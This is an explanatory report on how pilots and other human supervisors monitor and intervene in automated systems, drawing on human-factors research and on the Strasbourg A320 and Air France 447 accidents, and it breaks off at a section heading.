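# Explainability for pilots and other human supervisors of automated systems

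## What does it mean to supervise an automated system?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way for much of each flight. Power-station operators, some air traffic controllers and people who oversee driverless vehicles remotely also do this kind of work. Below, "supervisor" means anyone in this role, and "intervention" means correcting, overriding, stopping or taking over from the automation. To intervene well, a supervisor has to know what the machine is doing, and most of that knowledge comes through the machine's own displays. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have worried about this for about half a century.

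### A pilot, an autopilot and a descent

When an airliner begins its descent, the pilot dials in a lower altitude and chooses a mode for the autopilot, which then moves the controls. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it behaves and responds to a given input. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds the rate of descent the pilot has selected. In vertical navigation mode, it follows a path that the flight management computer has calculated from the planned route. A small display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active.

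Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The pilot in the descent has planned and instructed, and is now monitoring, perhaps occasionally adjusting the rate of descent. Disconnecting the autopilot would be an intervention, but interventions can also be much smaller. In the report's simplest case, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the door-open button while the doors are closing.

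The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor therefore always sees and acts through the computer. The supervisor may not even know whether the computer is adjusting its actions to outside events or carrying out a fixed list of commands. A manager with doubts can ask the staff, but a pilot has to rely on the instruments, the view from the window and whatever the designers chose to display.

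In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. One wrote that automation "has forced us to become system monitors more than pilots." About 85 percent flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, and many had invented their own routines for keeping track of the automation, such as reading each mode change aloud.

Air traffic controllers are in a similar position wherever software does part of their work. According to a US National Academies study of air traffic control, no one can build a complex system that will never fail, so controllers are still needed to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Operators of remotely piloted aircraft have the same duty, but they cannot feel a vibration or hear a change in the engine's sound. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) reports that pilots controlled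 most of the Air Force's remotely piloted fleet by setting waypoints or working through flight management computers.

### Situation awareness and workload

A supervisor needs to perceive what is happening, understand what it means, and foresee what comes next. The standard name for this is situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, defined it in 1988 as having these three levels, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses her definition.

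The descent shows how much the levels can differ. Suppose the aircraft is at 16,000 feet and must cross a point three minutes ahead at 10,000 feet, and the autopilot is in vertical speed mode, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who reads these figures correctly has reached the first level. The second level is understanding that this mode holds the selected rate regardless of the crossing point. The third is realizing that the aircraft will lose only 4,500 of the required 6,000 feet in three minutes, and so will cross 1,500 feet too high. Every number needed for that conclusion was on the instruments from the start, but a pilot could read them all without realizing that the aircraft would be too high.

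The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, across many fields, where people with better situation awareness also performed better. The number of studies that found a link doesn't measure how strong it is, and some of the link may come from skilled people being good at both.

Workload is the mental effort that a task demands, and too much or too little is bad for supervisors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016), in guidance on how few people can safely run a reactor, warns that high workload delays tasks or prevents people from doing them, and leaves people too little time to update their understanding of the plant's condition. Even a crew that copes may be unable to handle another complication. Too little work makes operators inattentive, a particular concern in highly automated plants where they mostly watch.

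Automation can cause both problems on the same flight. According to *Autonomous Horizons*, it tends to add work during take-off and landing, when pilots are already busy, and remove work in the cruise, when they have little to do. It also changes the kind of work pilots do. Bhana explains that an experienced pilot corrects the aircraft's pitch by hand almost without thinking, but has to think deliberately to read and interpret what the automation is doing. Some of the surveyed pilots therefore switched the autopilot off when they became overloaded.

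### Two meanings of "transparent"

Engineers use the word "transparent" for two nearly opposite things. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". People who build remote-controlled robots or computer networks want users to see through the technology. The operator of a robot arm, for example, should feel in direct contact with the object and forget the machinery. Human factors researchers usually want the operator to see into the machine and observe its goals, activities and limits. Skraaning and colleagues consider the clash serious enough to revive an older word, "apparency", for seeing-into.

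Pilots see through an aircraft's yaw damper, which makes small rudder movements to stop the tail from swinging, in the sense that they rarely notice it working. This leaves their attention free for other things. The design is reasonable for a device that fails safely and seldom needs help, but poor for one that a person has to correct, because people cannot correct what they have not noticed. From here on, transparency refers only to seeing into a system, meaning the degree to which the system shows its supervisor what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of the experiments, uses the term in the same way.

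An explanation is narrower. It gives the reasons for a particular output or action, such as why the autopilot levelled off early or why a planning tool recommended one route over another. *Human-AI Teaming* separates explanations, which usually look back at something the system has done, from displays that keep the supervisor up to date in real time. It argues that when time is short, people decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations help them later by improving their mental model, or understanding of how the machine behaves. It objects to extensive explanations at busy moments, but a pilot can take in a short one, such as a two-word label naming a failed sensor, at a glance.

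### The time budget

How short is short? The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which an intervention still works. For an intervention to succeed, everything the supervisor has to do must fit inside it:

**time available ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act**

The four terms follow a review of cognition research done for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also lists teamwork as a separate function. Teamwork takes time too, since two pilots may have to agree on what they are seeing. The Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which deals with fires in nuclear plants, defines available time as the time from when a cue appears, whether or not anyone has seen it, until harm would occur if nobody acted.

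In an invented example, a fault leaves a pilot 40 seconds to respond. The display in one cockpit shows only that something is wrong, while the display in another also shows the cause.

| Step | Cause not shown | Cause shown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 8 s | 8 s |
| Understand | 20 s | 6 s |
| Decide | 5 s | 5 s |
| Act | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 38 s | 24 s |
| Left over from 40 s | 2 s | 16 s |

Both pilots succeed on paper, but one has only two seconds to spare. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 report distinguishes a feasible action, which people can complete in the time available, from a reliable one, which different crews complete repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts is enough to show that an action is feasible. A reliable action needs time to spare, and the commission accepts a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible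 mistake. If each pilot first reaches for the wrong control and loses ten seconds undoing the error, the pilot who can see the cause still has six seconds left, and the other runs out of time.

An explanation can also do harm. If the display gave a paragraph of reasons that took the pilot 25 seconds to absorb, the total in the same calculation would be 43 seconds and the intervention would fail. In practice, people act to find out what is wrong and go back to look again, rather than working through the four steps in order, so the formula is best used to identify which steps take the most time.

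Sometimes no display can help operators act successfully in time. In those cases, the commission advises considering whether to automate the action. The Air Force has done this on its F-16s with a system that detects an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A supervisor can fail to intervene when the automation needs correcting, or can intervene when it is working properly. Accidents draw attention to the failure to act, but needless intervention also causes problems. For example, a pilot might think a descent looks too steep and disconnect the autopilot, when the flight computer had chosen that path to meet an altitude restriction further along. The pilot then has extra work and may miss the restriction.

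It would be easy to design against only missed interventions or only unnecessary ones. An alarm that sounds at every small deviation will make people step in more often, including when they should leave things alone, while a display that always indicates that all is well will make them step in less often, even when they should intervene. Supervisors need information that looks different when the automation is right and when it is wrong. Researchers call the result calibrated reliance, which means following the automation when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of transparency as helping people know when to take over and when not to.

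Increasing people's trust in the machine is therefore a bad goal. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who doubts a sound system wastes time checking its details. Sheridan and Hennessy also cited a 1982 experiment in which fairly inexperienced operators could hand a task to a computer algorithm. Some did so despite readily available evidence that they were better and faster at it themselves.

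Many of the pilots in Bhana's survey, by contrast, were deliberately suspicious of the automation. One treated it like "a bad copilot" whenever it was changing modes, and watched everything the aircraft did. That seems sensible when pilots know the automation is error-prone, but nobody can keep it up through a ten-hour flight on which nothing goes wrong. The survey recorded what pilots said they did and did not test whether the suspicious ones caught more faults.

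### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls this last difficulty the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, she writes, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's announcement of the paper, lists some of the causes, all of which get worse as the automation improves: people grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, trust the automation too much, and get bored.

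Supervisors lose time mostly in the first two steps of the time budget. *Autonomous Horizons* describes people who oversee automation as "out of the loop", slow to detect a problem and then slow to diagnose it. Training slides hosted by NASA likewise attribute poor responses during unexpected failures to breakdowns in noticing that something is wrong and in understanding what it is.

Despite this conundrum, better automation can make a system safer overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system fails once in 1,000 flights and its supervisor misses one failure in ten. That makes one uncorrected failure in 10,000 flights. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, but the supervisor, now out of practice, misses half the failures. There is now one uncorrected failure in 20,000 flights, so the rate has only halved even though the system fails a tenth as often. Anyone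 who assumed that the supervisor would still catch nine failures in ten would have expected one in 100,000.

One response is to hold automation back until it can do a task completely, so that nobody has to monitor a machine that almost never needs help. Young and Stanton, in *To automate or not to automate*, call this the "cliff-edge" principle. It is rather late to apply it to aviation. Bhana considers "un-automating" aircraft impractical because the industry depends on precise automated navigation to fit more flights into the sky and to cut noise and emissions.

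Another response is to keep the automation and show the supervisor more of what it is doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues raise the possibility of a "free lunch", in which transparency softens the conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation. There is reason to expect a smaller gain. *Autonomous Horizons* attributes the loss of situation awareness to interfaces that leave out needed information, the difficulty of monitoring for long periods, and the shift from performing a task to watching it. A better display directly addresses the missing information, but the pilot still has to watch. The same Air Force report also notes that pilots misread the automation's mode and fail to predict what it will do even when they are paying close attention to it.

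## Why do attentive supervisors lose track of what the automation is doing?

Pilots can watch their instruments carefully and still be wrong about what the autopilot will do next. People's skills fade without practice, and their attention drifts when nothing happens. Equipment can also correct a growing fault without any obvious sign, or change mode when nobody has touched a control. Designers need to know which of these causes is involved, because a pilot who isn't looking needs different help from one who looks but doesn't understand.

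### What people lose when they only watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the human side. It is mainly about process industries, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually monitoring and taking over.

Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the process like a novice. If the process then starts to swing, operators can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy handling is causing it. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

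Supervisors also lack a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to pick up what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. A supervisor has to start working out the situation after the problem begins, when a pilot flying by hand would already understand much of it.

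Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, write that the decline can begin after as little as 15 minutes. They also describe research in which pilots' minds wandered while their eyes stayed on the instruments, although the pilots could hold this off when they expected a short, important period. Pilots therefore can't be relied on to stay vigilant throughout a long cruise, though half an hour is not a fixed limit in a cockpit.

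Bainbridge argued that even a supervisor who never tired could not check a computer's decisions step by step as they happen. Companies install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If operators must follow the details, she argued, the computer should work by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. This was an early version of the demand for explainable systems.

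### Silent corrections

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate. Two years later this happened to a China Airlines 747. Its outer right engine slowly lost power. The autopilot countered the resulting pull to the right but eventually reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

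In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) used this case to argue that the trouble came from poor feedback rather than from "overautomation", which critics had blamed. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have made the same corrections, but would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The captain is not flying in either case, so the only difference is the first officer's commentary. Norman suggested that designers leave feedback out partly because the automatic equipment works perfectly well without it.

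One of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the first officer remarked that the approach was too low and the captain, who was incapacitated, didn't reply. The captain rarely replied to anything, so the silence didn't alarm the first officer. The case supports Norman's claim that missing feedback can do harm on its own. It also weakens his thought experiment a little, since human colleagues don't always supply the commentary he credits them with.

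The crews in Norman's examples did have the information, because the autopilots physically moved the pilots' own controls. In one incident, an airliner leaked fuel from one wing and the autopilot gradually turned the control wheel to keep the aircraft level. Nobody noticed the wheel until the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading, by which time the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the position of the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident.

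Feedback therefore has to attract attention, but Norman did not want more alarms, which already irritated and confused crews. He thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for a fuel leak or a failing engine. Nobody knew how to write one that would give sensible feedback on a fault the designers had not foreseen.

Better feedback would help with only some of the problems Bainbridge described. A remark about the growing correction might have alerted the China Airlines crew much earlier, but it would not have kept them practiced at flying by hand. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman himself emphasized complacency, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

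### Modes that change without a command

An autopilot with many modes can also cause mode confusion, in which the supervisor believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Each of the pilot's actions may then be correct for the mode the pilot believes is active but wrong for the actual one.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods examined this problem in their 1995 paper *How in the World Did We Get into That Mode?* On a simple device, the mode changes only when the user changes it, so a careful user can keep track by remembering what they did. Cockpit automation also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target or a limit, or as a side effect of an instruction about something else. A pilot who remembers every button press can therefore still be wrong about the current mode. For example, as an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot switches by itself from climb mode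 to one that levels the aircraft off.

Supervisors sometimes lose track because the automation fails to make a change they expect. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. It probably strayed partly because the pilots did not realize their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, and had never switched to following the planned route. Barshi, a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, wants displays to show the current state, any change about to happen, and any missing condition that is preventing an expected change. The last of these would have helped the pilots of flight 007.

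The cockpit's layout contributes too. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation from Boeing's research on mode awareness, Mumaw (2000) points out that pilots select modes on one panel but have to look at another, the flight mode annunciator, to confirm them and see what the autopilot is actually doing.

### Seeing the mode and missing its meaning

The natural remedy is to display the mode clearly and expect pilots to read it. Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested this in a 2007 study. Twenty airline pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They used real checklists and spoke to a simulated air traffic controller while equipment tracked their eyes. Afterwards, the researchers tested how well the pilots understood the automation.

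*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a study of 20 pilots. At three points, the researchers made the mode annunciator show the wrong mode for that part of the flight. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the wrong mode each time, but only one pilot noticed the error, and only once. The pilots spent 2.5 percent of their time looking at the annunciator, in glances averaging 0.4 seconds.

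This part of the experiment was somewhat unfair to the pilots, because the false modes did not alter the aircraft's behavior. Anyone who checked the altitude and speed would have found them correct. Another event did affect the flight. Air traffic control changed the cruising altitude, and when the pilot entered the new figure, the autopilot switched to a version of vertical navigation called VNAV ALT. In that mode the aircraft holds its altitude and won't start down at the planned point unless the pilot takes a further step.

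Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent point. According to Mumaw and Billman, nine of the other 16 had looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and done nothing, which leaves seven who never looked. A brighter or better-placed display might have helped those seven notice the words, but it would have done little for the nine who had already looked at them. Many of the pilots who missed the descent were surprised and could not say why the aircraft had stayed level.

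The pilots reasonably spent most of their attention on altitude, speed and attitude, which show directly what the aircraft is doing. But in VNAV ALT these look normal throughout the cruise, and the difference appears only when the aircraft fails to descend. A pilot could have foreseen this only from the mode display, and only by knowing what the abbreviation implied. In terms of situation awareness, the nine pilots perceived the mode but failed at either understanding or prediction.

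Other simulator studies in Sarter's review suggest that pilots often overlook the mode, though how often varies widely. In one study, pilots never looked at about 40 percent of 418 mode changes, and they did no better with changes they had made themselves. In another, at least one of the two pilots looked at the mode display for about 12 percent of the flight, several times the figure from 2007. In a further experiment, researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots to question them. The pilots remembered altitude and speed well, and they could say whether a mode was engaged but not which one.

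### More automation, harder failures

A pilot might lose track of the automation less often if it did less. Researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most used students as participants, and the tasks ranged from process control to flying. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.

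| What the experiments measured | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much performance changed. Only nine experiments measured the effects of a complete failure, and the result for workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

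The kind of help mattered a great deal. Some systems gather and analyze information, for instance by diagnosing a fault, and leave the person to choose what to do, while others also choose the action. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure, probably because people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation. Since there were so few experiments, and not all of them tested a complete failure, the figures are better evidence that the danger comes from automating the choice of action than of how large the danger is.

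The same analysis found no evidence that clearer displays reduced the decline, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Studies that deliberately add transparency test the question better.

### A formal test for interfaces

In 2002, Asaf Degani, then a NASA researcher, and the control theorist Michael Heymann published a method for finding some interface faults on paper, before they surprise pilots. The method represents both the machine and the user's understanding of it as state machines, which list the possible states and the events, such as a button press or reaching an altitude, that lead from one state to another.

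The analyst writes down the machine's states and events, then does the same for the picture that a user would form from the display and the manual. The picture can be simpler than the machine, since the user needs only the distinctions that matter for the task. The analyst then starts the two in matching states, applies every possible event to both, and examines each pair of states that can result. Three kinds of pair reveal a fault:

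- In an **error state**, the user's picture shows one mode and the machine is in another that behaves differently for the task.
- In a **blocking state**, the machine can make a relevant change that is missing from the user's picture.
- In an **augmenting state**, the user's picture contains a change that the machine cannot make.

An interface passes if none of these pairs can occur. A pilot whose mental model of a climb did not include the automatic level-off would be in a blocking state near the assigned altitude and would be surprised when the autopilot changed mode.

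A 747 pilot who expected a descent may have thought the autopilot was still following the planned path, which would be an error state. Or the pilot may have read "VNAV ALT" correctly but believed that the aircraft would descend in that mode, which would be an augmenting state. Mumaw and Billman acknowledge that eye-tracking data alone cannot distinguish the two. A more noticeable display might correct the first mistake, but the second calls for better training or a mode that behaves as pilots expect.

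### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. There were 96 people aboard, according to BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, and 87 of them died.

Besides vertical speed mode, the A320's autopilot had a flight path angle mode, in which the pilot set the slope of the descent in degrees. Pilots switched between the modes with a button, set the value for either one with the same knob, and read it in the same small window. The window showed a slope of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", omitting the last two zeros.

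The two settings differ by a factor of four at approach speed. For a descent at a steady angle:

**descent rate = groundspeed × tan(angle)**

At a groundspeed of 140 knots, or about 14,180 feet per minute, "-3.3" gives a descent of about 820 feet per minute, because the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577. The setting "-33" gives a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which at the same speed is a slope of about 13 degrees.

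The heights are consistent with this. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by a German university group, puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. The aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, nine nautical miles from the beacon. On a 3.3-degree slope, it would have been at 4,300 feet. Losing 2,380 feet takes about 43 seconds at the full rate of descent, so the crew had roughly that long to notice the problem, understand it and pull up.

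The pilots were busy with other tasks. According to the investigators' conclusions, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the pilots' workload suddenly peaked. The radar guidance had not lined the aircraft up in time, so they had to correct their course, prepare for landing and begin the descent all at once. The investigators identified the excessive rate of descent, and the crew's failure to correct it, as the key event.

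The investigators were much less sure why the aircraft descended so fast. The cockpit recording indicated that the crew intended a 3.3-degree slope, but according to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, the commission could not conclusively establish that the crew had selected vertical speed mode by mistake. It also did not rule out a failure of the control unit. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* records that the commission still thought the design of the controls could have contributed.

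Even if a pilot made a mistake, it was not necessarily mode confusion. Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* includes two possible slips among its hypotheses. The captain may have forgotten to change mode and then dialled in 3.3, thinking it was an angle. Or he may have meant to use vertical speed but dialled 3.3 out of habit, having worked out that figure while preparing the approach. Only the first slip fits the definition of mode confusion, because in the second he had the right mode in mind but entered the wrong number.

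Applied to this interface, Degani and Heymann's method has four pairs of states to examine. The rates again assume 140 knots.

| Actual mode | Mode in the pilot's picture | Descent the pilot wants | Digits dialled | Actual descent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | Angle | 3.3 degrees | 33 | 820 ft/min | Match |
| Vertical speed | Vertical speed | 800 ft/min | 08 | 800 ft/min | Match |
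| Vertical speed | Angle | 3.3 degrees | 33 | 3,300 ft/min | Error state |
| Angle | Vertical speed | 800 ft/min | 08 | 200 ft/min | Error state |

Whether the analysis finds error states depends on what the analyst assumes the pilot reads. A decimal point and a small label distinguished the two modes. If the pilot reads those cues, each button press changes the pilot's picture of the mode along with the mode itself, and the interface passes. The interface fails if the pilot reads only the digits, because both modes show "33".

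A design can therefore pass the test and still depend on a busy pilot noticing a decimal point at night. The method doesn't measure how noticeable a cue is, but an analyst can rerun it with one cue removed and see whether an error state appears. One does appear for the A320, and it allows a mistake that sends the aircraft toward the ground. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with all four digits.

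### Would training and discipline be enough?

An airline manager might fairly reply that these are failures of professionalism. "VNAV ALT" was on the display, the decimal point was in the window, and four of the 20 pilots in the simulator got the descent right. Pilots who knew their modes and checked them every time would have avoided most of these surprises.

This is partly right, particularly where people lack knowledge. Mumaw's presentation found that airlines taught pilots how to operate the automation but little about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. Airlines expected them to learn the rest on the job, where the system's logic is hard to infer and there is often nobody to ask. An explanation of VNAV ALT, with practice, could well have helped the nine pilots who read the mode's name and did nothing. None of the 18 pooled experiments let the automation fail during training,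 so their results may overstate the harm to a well-trained crew.

Discipline is a weaker remedy, because exhortation does not lengthen anyone's attention span. The second officer in Norman's re-enactment missed the control wheel even though he had read about that mistake. It is also unclear what a disciplined pilot should do, since Sarter's review found that existing guidance mostly describes the desired result, such as effective monitoring, and rarely how to achieve it. The FAA complained of unacceptably frequent lapses in awareness of autopilot modes in 1996, and an industry working group was still raising concerns about monitoring in 2013. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, treat monitoring as making sense of the flight, more than moving the eyes around the instruments in a set order. On that view, a rule to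 look at the annunciator more often addresses the smaller part of the problem.

Instructors were still warning about such surprises in autumn 2026. Trescott (2026), in *Automation Surprises*, advises pilots flying on instruments to work out their next two tasks, down to the individual button presses. Preparing too early, for example by setting an altitude or activating a procedure, can trigger an unwanted change, so pilots also need to know how to undo one. At an industry safety meeting that October, the pilot Alex Fiorini told colleagues that they must know when automation stops helping (Aviation Week, *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*, 2026).

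Warnings like these show that the problem persists, but not how common it is. A surprise that the crew corrects within seconds may never reach an incident database. The simulator studies are better evidence of how easily pilots miss a mode than of how often they miss one in service.

Training also becomes harder to provide as the equipment improves. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice on the job. When operators rarely have to intervene, they must practice in a simulator, which can't be programmed with faults that nobody has anticipated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in operator training.

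## What happens when the system's signals are ambiguous or contradict each other?

A pilot may overlook a mode change that the panel shows correctly, but the signals themselves can also cause difficulty. Two signals may disagree, a correct signal may appear without its reason, or a crew may face more messages than it can read. Investigators documented all of these problems across three flights between February 2009 and November 2010, two of which ended in fatal crashes.

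### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had just left for a rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the last four and a half minutes of the flight almost second by second.

An airliner calculates its speed from pitot probes, small tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. A blocked probe measures too little pressure, so the calculated speed falls even though the aircraft is still flying normally. Ice crystals probably blocked the A330's three probes, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

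The computers compare the three speeds and discard any that differs too much from the others. At 2:10:05, when the speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected with a loud warning, and the automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. In normal law the A330 cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law it can stall, and the pilot gets only a warning.

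Several computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but no message reported it. The ECAM, the screen that lists faults, showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

The copilot in the right-hand seat took over and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The altimeter reading had falsely dropped by about 300 feet when the probes froze. BEA could explain the first pull as a startled reaction, perhaps encouraged by that drop, but it could not establish why he kept pulling.

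Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He was right, but neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. In that procedure, the crew switches off the automatic systems and sets a known nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft safe without any speed reading.

One of the systems the pilots should have switched off was the flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer. The bars disappear when fewer than two valid speed sources remain and return automatically when two agree again. On this flight they disappeared and returned several times. Before the failure, they had guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, they guided him to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, and later at 1,400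 feet per minute. Only the small text of the mode annunciator showed the change. A pilot who saw the bars return could reasonably assume that their guidance was valid again, and BEA thought it likely that this pilot followed them.

### A warning that stopped at the wrong time

The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall", began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. It was correct. At that height and speed, the angle at which the wing met the air, called the angle of attack, was normally only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold. Each degree corresponds to about 25 knots, so the margin in speed was small:

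**1.5 degrees × 25 knots per degree ≈ 38 knots**

The climb had already cost the aircraft about 50 knots.

Much of what the crew could see and hear conflicted with the stall warning. The warning had first sounded twice, for about a second or less each time, which made it easy to dismiss as false. An altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds. The flight director was displaying a nose-up command. As the frozen probes cleared, the displayed speed jumped, so the arrow that predicts future speed indicated acceleration. The airframe was shaking, which on an A330 is a sign of an approaching stall, but the copilots had been trained to associate shaking with excessive speed as well. The pilot applied full thrust, as he might for a stall, but kept the nose up, as he might for an overspeed. Neither copilot mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds it lasted.

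Then it stopped, though the stall was getting worse. The vanes that measure angle of attack need a proper airflow to work, so the computers ignore them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and without them the stall warning cannot sound. The rule prevents false alarms at very low speeds. Flight 447, however, was now falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up, and so little air was entering the probes head-on that the measured speeds fell below the limit. The warning therefore responded to the stick in reverse:

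| Pilot's action | Effect on the measurements | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the nose up | Speed reads below 60 knots and the computers ignore angle of attack | Silent |
| Lowers the nose | Speed rises above 60 knots and angle of attack counts again, still above 35 degrees | Sounds |
| Raises the nose again | Speed falls back below 60 knots | Silent |

Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But to anyone judging by the warning, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall and pulling back to end it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the returning warning by raising the nose.

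The captain came back into the cockpit at about the moment the warning first stopped. He had not seen the climb, and from then on he heard the warning repeatedly start and stop. BEA thought this made the situation considerably harder for him to analyze, but also that it was probably too late to recover the aircraft, which hit the sea at 2:14:28. The reversed warning cannot explain how the aircraft came to stall, since the crew had already let it sound for almost a minute, but it may help explain why the captain did not recognize the stall either.

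### What could the copilots have worked out?

In the original fault, the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. In BEA's simulation of roughly the first 50 seconds, an A330 whose pilot did nothing rolled gradually to the left but barely changed height. The sensor failure therefore left the crew plenty of time, but the climb used it up.

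The copilots also had enough evidence to realize that they were slowing down. Their altimeters, though slightly off, showed the climb, and an aircraft that climbs steeply has to pay for the height with speed. If thrust only balances drag, then:

**(new speed)² = (old speed)² − 2 × gravity × height gained**

An A330 cruising at 35,000 feet moves through the air at about 460 knots, and a climb of 3,000 feet reduces that to about 380. Flight 447 lost more speed because its thrust was too low even for level flight. No pilot would do this calculation in an emergency, but basic training covers the principle that climbing trades speed for height, and BEA thought a better grasp of it could have helped the pilots considerably. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb from the instruments and told his colleague to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

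### Other crews survived the same failure

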